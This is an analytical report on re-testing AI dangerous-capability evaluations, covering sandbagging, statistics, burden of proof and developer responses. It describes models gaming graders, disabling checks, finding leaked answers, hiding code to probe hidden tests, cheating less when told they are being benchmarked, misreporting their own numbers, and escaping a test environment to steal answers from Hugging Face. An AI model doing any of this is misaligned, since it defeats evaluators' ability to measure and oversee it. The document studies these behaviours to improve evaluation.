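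Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a 30% chance that it has the ability and each test has a 50% chance of finding it, and a 10% chance that it is sandbagging, meaning that it has the ability and will hide it from every tester. If four independent evaluators then all report low scores, the chance that the model has an ability their tests could have found falls from 30% to about 3%. The chance that it is sandbagging rises from 10% to about 14%, because none of the four did anything that could have detected sandbagging.

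## Checking whether the new successes are real

Giving a model more tools, tokens and attempts in a re-test also gives it more chances to score without doing the task. A success is stronger evidence than a failure only if it is genuine, so the evaluator has to read the successful runs at least as carefully as the failed ones. This is easy to neglect because the challenger expected a high score and the tester has spent weeks trying to get one.

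### How a score comes out too high

Reward hacking means getting credit through a shortcut instead of the ability the testers want to measure. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, searched its old logs for reward hacking and found two main types. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring program without solving the problem.

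The contamination often came from a web search. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for text in the flag's format and submitted what it found. CAISI counted three successes of this kind by GPT-5 and one by o3. Agents also found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Using tasks newer than the model's training data does not prevent this, because the model finds the answer during the test.

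The clearest grader gaming came from CVE-Bench, where a model has to use a known software flaw to produce some effect on a server. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would send the server into an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data instead, the server stopped responding, and the scoring program recorded a success. In a coding test, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the program fail, but it disabled the check.

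Successful cheating of each type appeared in at most 0.3% of logs on Cybench and the coding benchmark, but in 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. These figures are lower bounds and come from models that are now old. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so a re-tester who discovers one false success should check that task for every model.

Scores can also be wrong when the model has done nothing improper. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical analysis that had affected its published measurements. Finding that mistake required checking the calculation rather than reading transcripts. Outsiders can check METR's calculations because it publishes its analysis code and data.

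Human help is harder to classify. A tester may restart a stalled agent, as Irregular did with GPT-5.3-Codex, repair a tool mid-run, or hint at which lead is most promising. Some of this is realistic if the threat model has a skilled attacker working with the AI system, since the attacker would do the same, but not if the concern is a model acting alone. The evaluator should log every human message and, where help came before a success, rerun the task without it.

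### Reading the runs

METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. It flags suspicious runs using AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review the flagged runs and decide which to re-score. Including set-up and repairs, the evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. An evaluator with only a few days may have to choose between making more runs and reading the ones it has.

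CAISI had too many logs for people to read, so it used AI models to review them, as its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes. The reviewers became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task, because they could then flag any success the tested model had reached another way. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much and having people reject the false alarms. It also recommends using several reviewer models. When they disagree, the rule they are applying may be unclear.

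Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models in its study had tried to cheat on cyber tasks. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

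AISI's page shows the rates only in a chart, but Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the figures, which cover 475 runs of each model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures count attempts to cheat, most of which may have gained the model nothing. The automated monitor used to produce them can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. It saw no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and thinks training methods matter a good deal.

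Private or newly written tasks are the best protection against leaked answers. OpenAI also suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before starting work on it. A model may also have seen leaked answers if it scores close to its rivals on public tests but well below them on private ones. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, the model scored 74% on the public coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, against 79% for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private benchmark built by CAISI, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 60%. Leaked answers could produce that pattern, but so could a real difference in skill, because PortBench tests a different kind of programming.

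### METR's estimates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR sets its time horizons at a 50% success rate, where AISI's study of token budgets used 80%. It estimates them by fitting a curve to the results, roughly

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so its estimate depends mostly on the long ones, and METR doesn't have many of those. Re-scoring a few runs can therefore change h a great deal.

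METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. People then read the runs and found that some successes came from reward hacking. When METR stopped counting those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol was worse. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

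| Treatment of the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks. Its later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

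Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The usual rule counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this rule put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. That ranking may be too low, because Sol may have been able to do some of the tasks without cheating.

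In a dispute, a developer could cite the strict figure as evidence that its model is below a threshold, even though the testers never saw an honest attempt at the hardest tasks. The better remedy is to close the loophole, state the rule clearly and run those tasks again, treating the cheating runs as missing data until then.

METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own measurement was so unreliable, METR relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable, but it made the second opinion partly dependent on the developer's own figures. METR's conclusion was also weaker than the one in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which placed Sol below High, the lower of the two thresholds. METR's conclusion did not address whether Sol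 was below High.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood the review to be about confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions in response, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Some newer models appear to cheat much less. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that in tests by the security firm Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. A low rate would make some re-tests easier to score if it means the model has stopped cheating rather than got better at hiding it. METR had said in its Sol report that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could make it more concerned, because the model might be hiding the misbehaviour.

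A little evidence supports METR's worry. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task built to tempt models into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely that peralice at first took the few flagged runs for errors by the grading program. Closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers used in its own code. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a good reason to read what a model did as well as its account of it.

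### When the shortcut is the dangerous skill

In a hacking test, the model is supposed to go where the target's owner does not want it. AISI gives each task a scope and a set of rules, and counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope or breaks the rules, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. This definition works for scoring, but a criminal using the model won't stay within the scope and may welcome a route that the test's designers never thought of.

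So the evaluator has to ask whether the model completed the task and, separately, whether it showed an ability that the threat model is about:

| What the model did | Should the task count as solved? | What it shows about dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Found the answer in an online walkthrough | No | Very little |
| Crashed the server with a flood of data | No, if the task was to exploit a particular flaw | It can use a crude and well-known attack |
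| Broke into the target through a flaw nobody planned | Depends on the rules | Often as much as the intended solution would |
| Broke into the testing system and took the answer | No | Possibly a great deal, depending on how well defended the system was |

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an extreme case of the last row. OpenAI's models were working on ExploitGym when they went looking for the solutions. According to OpenAI, the models used a zero-day flaw to reach the open internet, then chained further weaknesses to take the answers from Hugging Face's production database. An ExploitGym score based on stolen answers would be worthless, but the theft was much better evidence of the models' hacking ability than a good score would have been. An evaluator who threw those runs out as cheating would have lost the most important result.

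AISI once misconfigured a cyber task so that no model could solve it. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems. This is a serious finding about what the model will try to do, but a failed attempt adds much less to an estimate of what the model can do.

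Unclear rules make these checks harder. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench told models to use only the information and files provided. A model that downloaded the target's source code, as a human researcher would, therefore broke the rules, even though CAISI thought this perfectly reasonable. The new instructions allow it, forbid looking up the exploit, and warn that crashing the server by other means will count as a failure. With better instructions, CAISI's reviewer models raised fewer false alarms.

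The developer and the critic should agree on these classifications before the runs begin. Otherwise the developer will want to count every unplanned route as cheating, while the critic will want to count it as a legitimate success.

### How often a re-test raises the result

The best-known re-runs, which used better harnesses and larger token budgets, mostly produced higher scores, some of them much higher. Other re-runs produced lower scores. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. The two results are compatible because the released o3 was a different model from the one in the announcement, Epoch AI used a later version of the problem set, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power.

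CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro also gave a lower estimate than the developer's. By DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. But CAISI based its estimate largely on benchmarks for which DeepSeek had not reported results. When CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to check its set-up, it reproduced DeepSeek's result.

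CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look weak. But it used small token budgets for the coding and hacking tests, at most 1 million tokens by its own weighted count. It also concedes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Because the American models had the same limits, the comparison between models is fairer than any single score, but DeepSeek's scores may still understate what a determined user could get from it.

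*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found another Chinese model well behind the leaders. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target in 41 browser-engine tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. It did complete AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The assessment doesn't compare its results with figures from Kimi's developer, Moonshot, so it can't be counted as an upward or downward revision.

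The o3 and DeepSeek results are also a poor guide to disputes about danger. A developer advertising a model wants a high score and will have worked hard to get one, so a second tester has little room to improve on it, but a developer reporting that its model is below a threshold benefits from a low score. For that reason alone, re-tests will probably raise below-threshold scores more often than advertised ones. METR's report on Sol is closer to the kind of case that matters, and it agreed with the developer on the points it covered.

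A long list of upward revisions would exaggerate how often first scores are too low, because people contest the scores that look suspiciously low, and a score can be low through bad luck. Suppose that 100 models each have an even chance of answering any question correctly on a test of 50 questions. Their average score will be about 50%, but the ten unluckiest will average about 38%. If critics contest those ten results and someone repeats the same test, the ten models' average will rise to about 50%. The re-test will seem to have found 12 points of missing capability, even though neither the models nor the testing improved.

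Publication adds to the effect. A re-test that doubles a model's score is news, while one that lands within two points of the original may never leave the evaluator's files. METR publishes a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. That is a sensible policy, but it can leave out measurements that fall apart, and METR warns against treating its list as a complete record. (It did report Sol's, with all the problems.)

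Evaluators looking for a dangerous ability usually keep the best score from any test. If a second test is exactly as good as the first, its score will be higher about half the time, and the best score will rise. The best score falls only if someone rechecks a success and finds that it was false. Downward revisions therefore probably depend on people re-reading successful runs, which is slow work that an evaluator may skip.

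Nobody seems to have systematically counted re-tests and their results. In the cases on record, the score usually rose when the first set-up was plainly weak and the second tester improved it. These cases do not show that most re-tests of below-threshold findings would raise the result. A proper count would need evaluators to register each re-test before running it and publish the result whatever it was. The largest known increases would contribute little to such a count, because they came from research on public benchmarks, where nobody was disputing a threshold.

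## Deciding what the second result changes

After a re-test, the developer and the challenger have two results for the same model, and each will usually prefer a different one. They can avoid much of the argument over which result to use by agreeing beforehand what each possible result would change. The example below shows why the details of that agreement matter. The dispute and its test results are invented, but an evaluator would do the same calculations with real ones.

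### The developer's result: 0 in 100

Suppose a danger threshold is set as a success rate per attempt. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model reaches the threshold if it succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that spreads through a network and causes damage. A developer gives its model a long cyber task, breaking into a simulated company network. The model fails in all 100 independent attempts, so the developer concludes that it is below the threshold.

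Zero successes do not prove a success rate of zero, although the usual formula for error bars implies it. The formula uses the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed rate and n the number of attempts, and that is zero whenever p is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such error bars are also too narrow on small tests in general. An exact method asks how high the true rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of 100 straight failures:

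(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%.

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the model succeeds in less than about 3% of attempts with that harness, those tools and that token budget. The bound applies only to that set-up.

Zero successes in 100 tries is also less reassuring than it looks. If the true success rate is 2%, an attacker who makes 100 tries has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), yet the developer would still see 100 failures 13% of the time. At 95% confidence, the developer's result rules out only a success chance above 95% for an attacker with 100 tries. To lower that limit to 10%, the developer would need about 2,850 failures in a row. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, concludes more generally that when an attacker can make far more attempts than the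 tester did, the data support only a lower bound on the attacker's chances.

All this assumes that the attacker's tries are independent and failures have no consequences. If the company's defenders lock the attacker out after three tries, a 2% success rate per try gives only about a 6% chance of success overall.

### The re-test: 4 in 40, then 2 in 40

A critic notices that the developer stopped each attempt at 5 million tokens. An independent evaluator re-tests the model with 50 million tokens per attempt and a better harness, and it succeeds in 4 of 40 attempts (10%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 24%).

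Reviewers then read the four successful runs. In one, the model had found a published solution online. In another, it had used a password that a tester left in a file by mistake. Counting these two runs as failures leaves 2 successes in 40, or 5%, with an interval of about 1% to 17%. Excluding them as missing data instead gives 2 in 38, which makes no practical difference here.

The developer's upper bound of 3% applied only to the weaker set-up, so the estimate of 5% doesn't contradict it. Two successes are not quite enough to show that the new set-up caused the improvement. If it made no difference, both successes would still fall among the evaluator's 40 attempts rather than the developer's 100 about 8% of the time. With all four successes, the figure would have been 0.6%.

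Pooling the tests, as the developer might suggest, would be a mistake. The pooled rate is 2 in 140, or 1.4%, but a capable attacker would use the better harness, so failures with the worse one are weak evidence of how often the attack would work.

### If the threshold is 1%, 5% or 20%

Suppose the two sides agree to overturn the finding if the whole interval is above the threshold, confirm it if the whole interval is below, and call anything else inconclusive.

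| Threshold per attempt | Counting all four successes | After review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Overturned | Inconclusive, narrowly |
| 5% | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 20% | Inconclusive | Confirmed, for this set-up |

The review changed two of the three verdicts, both in the developer's favour. This is a good reason to have people who don't know the threshold decide which successes are genuine.

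When the threshold is 1%, the choice of formula for the interval can decide the outcome. After review, the exact interval for 2 in 40 starts at 0.6%, just below the threshold. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals too wide in practice and recommend others, including the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 1.4% to 16.5%, which would overturn the finding. Either method is defensible, but an evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the result is also choosing whether the finding stands.

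With a threshold of 5%, the re-test was too small. Even 10 successes in 100 attempts would give an interval of 4.9% to 17.6%, which includes the threshold.

If the threshold is 20%, the developer wins the dispute, but the threshold itself looks odd. A model that succeeds 19% of the time is below it, yet an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. That threshold makes sense only if each attempt takes a lot of money or effort, or if a single failure ends the attack. Otherwise, the threshold should specify the chance of success over a whole campaign with a stated number of tries.

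### Choosing the best of 20 harnesses

The invented result of 4 in 40 could also come from selective reporting. Suppose the evaluator had built 20 harnesses, tried each one 40 times and reported only the best. If every harness had a true success rate of 5%, they would average 2 successes each. The best would typically have 5 (12.5%), and about 95% of the time it would have at least 4 (10%), even though no harness was truly better than 5%.

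The lower threshold has the same problem. If the true success rate were only 1%, the best of 20 harnesses would still produce two or more successes about 71% of the time.

Running the chosen harness again on the same task removes this luck, and its score should fall back to about 5%. But only held-out tasks can show whether the harness contains tricks specific to that task.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, show that a gain can disappear completely. They had AI models revise a harness repeatedly, using feedback from 45 command-line tasks. They then used 10 more tasks to choose the best version and tested it on another 34. Compared with the original harness, the score rose by 1.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, did not change for GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini, so there was no gain on average.

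Better harnesses can still help. Human experts have made large improvements to weak harnesses, as Project Naptime did. Wang and colleagues point out that a simple shell tool is already enough for most of the command-line tasks that models can solve. On a set of unfamiliar video games, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its own harness as it played raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. The model adapted to each game separately and did not carry one harness over to new games.

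An attacker who cares about one company's network would adapt the harness to that network. A re-test can therefore allow the model to adapt its harness to a held-out target, as long as the model starts afresh there and the adaptation counts towards the token budget. The evaluator must not tune on the target first and then report only the final attempts.

Held-out tasks don't rule out every shortcut. *Bad Genius* (2026) distinguishes shortcuts that work on one task from those that work across a whole benchmark because all its tasks share a format or marking procedure. The second kind still works on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) also found that a gain on held-out tasks can come from a pattern that both sets of tasks share. In a cyber test, for instance, the target file might be in the same folder on every network. At least some held-out tasks should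 therefore come from different designers or use a different layout.

### Terms to agree before the test

Suppose the two sides settle on a 5% threshold and plan a larger re-test. They might agree terms like these:

| Matter | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| What overturns the finding | At least 17 genuine successes in 200 attempts on held-out networks |
| What confirms it | No more than 3 |
| What is inconclusive | Anything from 4 to 16 |
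| Burden of proof | On the developer: an inconclusive result counts as above the threshold |
| Treatment of the model meanwhile | Stricter safeguards for up to six weeks |
| When testing stops | After 200 attempts, or earlier under a rule both sides have accepted |
| Who sees the results | The evaluator alone until the end, then both sides at once, then the public in summary |
| How long the answer holds | Six months, or until a listed change occurs |

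The cut-offs of 17 and 3 successes are the points where the exact interval for 200 attempts first falls entirely above or entirely below 5%. If the true rate is 10%, the re-test will overturn the finding about 80% of the time. If it is 1%, the re-test will confirm the finding about 86% of the time. If it is exactly 5%, the result will almost certainly be inconclusive, and no practical number of attempts will change that.

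The 200 attempts would be spread over several networks, so they support a claim about those networks better than one about networks in general. Ye cites a finding from repeated coding tests that a simple pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the problems tested and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. If the threshold concerns company networks in general, the evaluator should add networks before adding attempts on each one.

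Publishing the terms makes it harder for either side to reinterpret them. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a standard protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them afterwards. Two of the researchers work at the European Commission's AI Office.

Neither side should see partial results, because whichever side was ahead would want to stop the test early. After 60 attempts, for example, a challenger would want to stop if eight had succeeded, and a developer would if none had. When the test ends, both sides need the scores, the classification of each success and enough detail to check the method. The public report can leave out the working attacks but should include the outcome, whichever side it favors.

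### When to stop

An evaluator who keeps checking the result and stops as soon as it looks significant will find danger too often. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that continuously checking an ordinary significance test is certain to produce a false positive eventually. They recommend tests that remain valid whenever the auditor stops.

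One such test works like a series of fair bets. In the invented dispute, where the threshold is 1%, the evaluator might bet that the true rate is 5%. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 5 (5% ÷ 1%) after each success and by about 0.96 (95% ÷ 99%) after each failure. If the true rate is 1% or less, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check the stake after every attempt and overturn the finding as soon as it reaches 20.

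With 4 successes in 40 attempts, the stake would be about 142, well above what is needed to overturn the finding. With 2 successes, it would be about 5, and the evaluator would have to continue testing. A third success by the 47th attempt would then overturn the finding.

In a re-test, the challenger can win early, but the developer has to wait until the agreed attempts are over. Zhou and colleagues describe an audit as a choice between two hypotheses: that the system has no serious failures, and that the auditor's strategy will find one within a fixed budget. They prove that no valid test can reliably reject the second hypothesis before the budget runs out.

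Passing an audit proves only that the auditor's strategy did not find a failure. When Zhou and colleagues simulated audits of artificially damaged models, auditors with poor sampling plans often passed systems that had real failures. The simulations covered science questions and medical notes, not dangerous capabilities, but a weak re-tester could pass a dangerous model for the same reason.

### Burden of proof and the model's treatment meanwhile

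The case for treating a disputed model as above the threshold until the re-test ends has four premises:

1. If the model is above the threshold and the developer treats it as below, the harm could be severe and permanent.
2. If the model is below and the developer treats it as above for a while, the loss is much smaller.
3. The complaint gives a real reason to doubt the finding.
4. The developer is best placed to remove the doubt, so it should bear the burden while the doubt lasts.

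A developer that has published a threshold has more or less accepted premise 1. Its objections are usually about delay, cost and tactical complaints.

Delay and cost count against premise 2, and both legitimate users and the developer bear the loss. The re-test is cheap by comparison. AISI and Irregular found an average cost of $10 per attempt, so 200 attempts would cost roughly $2,000 in computing, though staff time would add a good deal more.

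How much smaller the loss has to be depends on how likely the model is to be above the threshold. If wrongly clearing it would be 20 times as bad as wrongly restricting it, restriction is worthwhile whenever that probability exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If it would be only twice as bad, the probability has to exceed 1 in 3. These ratios are invented too, and nobody can measure them precisely, but they help show what the two sides disagree about. A developer could accept the precautionary principle for pathogens but reject it for a modest improvement in phishing emails.

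The ratio also depends on which safeguards the developer has to adopt. Extra monitoring of the kind OpenAI used when it provisionally classified Astra as Critical is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model that thousands of companies already use.

The objection about tactical complaints is aimed at premise 3, and I find no good general answer to it except a filter.

A challenger should have to identify a specific weakness in the original test, such as a 5-million-token limit on a task that takes a skilled person days, or show a genuine success by the model. Asserting that the developer must have missed something should not be enough. Otherwise, a rival could file a complaint just before every launch. An organisation that repeatedly makes baseless complaints could lose its right to trigger automatic precautions.

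For premise 4, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on Judge Weeramantry's dissenting opinion in New Zealand's attempt to continue its case over nuclear tests. He thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when a threatened harm may be irreversible, because the party causing the threat may hold most of the information about it. An AI developer may also hold most of the information, since it has the weights, the transcripts and the helpful-only version of the model. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further and objects to letting companies continue until a third party demonstrates danger.

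The developer can fairly reply that no test can prove a dangerous ability is absent, so it could never meet a requirement to prove that. The burden of proof has to be one the developer can meet, such as showing that the model succeeds in at most 3 of 200 attempts with a set-up that both sides accept.

The parties' incentives are a reason to require stricter safeguards during the dispute, but only for a limited time. The developer controls access to the model. If it can sell the model freely during the dispute, it gains from every week it delays the evaluator, whereas stricter safeguards give it a reason to hurry. The challenger has a reason to prolong the dispute while those safeguards apply, so they should lapse after an agreed period unless the developer caused the delay. It is sensible for the challenger to bear the burden of showing that a re-test is warranted, and for the developer to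 bear the burden of proof after that. The EU's interim measures are harder to obtain than these safeguards would be, since they require urgency and an apparent breach of the law.

### How long the answer holds

A genuine success remains valid evidence of the ability for as long as the same weights are in use, although better safeguards may make the ability harder to reach. A low score goes out of date even if nobody changes the model.

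Suppose the model in the invented dispute has a true success rate of 0.2% per attempt. There is about an 82% chance that all 100 of the developer's attempts would fail. An attacker who can afford 100 attempts has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. If the price of computing falls by 90%, the same money buys 1,000 attempts and the chance rises to about 86%. A new public harness could have a similar effect as soon as it is released.

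*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that developers can't run evaluations constantly. It describes the usual practice of leaving a safety buffer, measured in months or in "effective compute", and choosing a passing score meant to show that the model is still at least that far from the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such buffers are reliable, because a dangerous ability might appear without the expected warning signs, and a better elicitation method could bring out the ability and the warning signs at the same time.

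An expiry date should therefore come with a list of events that end the finding early, such as further training, new tools, a large fall in price, or a published technique that clearly improves scores on similar tasks. AISI considers repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities over time. Some could be partial, with the evaluator running the stored model on a few of the hardest tasks and continuing only if the score had risen. EU law already lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the risks change significantly.

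### Three objections to relying on a re-test

After any negative result, a challenger can say that the evaluator should have tried harder. If that were enough to justify another test, disputes would never end. The agreed budget sets a practical limit, provided that it matches the resources of the attacker in the threat model. Once a test has used that budget, the challenger should need something new to justify another, such as a technique that was not available before.

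This answer works better for misuse than for a model acting on its own. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* distinguishes between bounding what a human adversary could get out of a model and bounding what the model might do if ordinary use unlocks dangerous behaviour by chance. Testers can imitate a criminal with $5,000 and a month to spare, but it is much less clear whom they should imitate when the concern is the model itself. A challenger who asks for more elicitation in that case may well be right.

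Two tests may also share a blind spot. If each has a 50% chance of missing a real ability and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 25% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 50% and the second test adds nothing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* gives some reason to expect shared mistakes. It mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal, and that the same few outside evaluators, whose funding was also concentrated, recurred across developers. The map covers only what the organisations disclosed, and evaluators who share a funder don't necessarily share a method, but evaluators in a small field can easily settle on the same threat models and harnesses.

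The second evaluator can reduce the overlap by designing its tasks before reading the developer's and by trying its method on a control model known to have the ability. Neither step helps with a danger that nobody has thought of, and agreement between testers can't rule one out.

The last objection is that developers release models so quickly that a re-test may finish too late, when millions of people are already using the disputed model or the developer has replaced it. But a replaced model often remains on sale, and a high score for it is a strong reason to suspect that its more capable successor would score high too. The re-test may also reveal a fault in the developer's method, such as too low a token limit, that the developer would otherwise repeat on the next model. A low score for the old model is much weaker evidence about its successor, which may be able to do what the old model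 could not.

Speed still matters. The two sides can save time by agreeing on the terms and preparing the tasks before release. The evaluator can also use a sequential rule to report a clear danger without waiting for the last attempt.

### Whether developers act on outside findings

A convincing result may change nothing if the developer has no duty to act on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision or hold a veto. An outsider reading them could not easily predict what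 a company would do after a bad result.

The scores involve judgement, and they measure written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework requires. Some of the companies have since revised their frameworks.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for evidence of how companies responded to outside evaluations. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 211 findings of possible safety hazards in particular models or developers' systems, 179 of which met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. They found signs that policymakers had taken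 up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The study probably understates how often companies respond. A developer may fix a weakness quietly, or announce a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator who prompted it, and neither would count as a response. Some of the findings were also not about dangerous capabilities below a disputed threshold, so the 86% figure does not estimate how often a developer would ignore a successful re-test. But a challenger who sees no response is in much the same position whether the company ignored the finding or fixed the problem quietly.

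The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up. The parties to a re-test could write a simple version of these procedures into their terms. If the evaluator overturns the finding, the developer would have, say, 14 days to adopt the safeguards its framework requires and publish what it has done. The evaluator would then get access again to check that the safeguards work.
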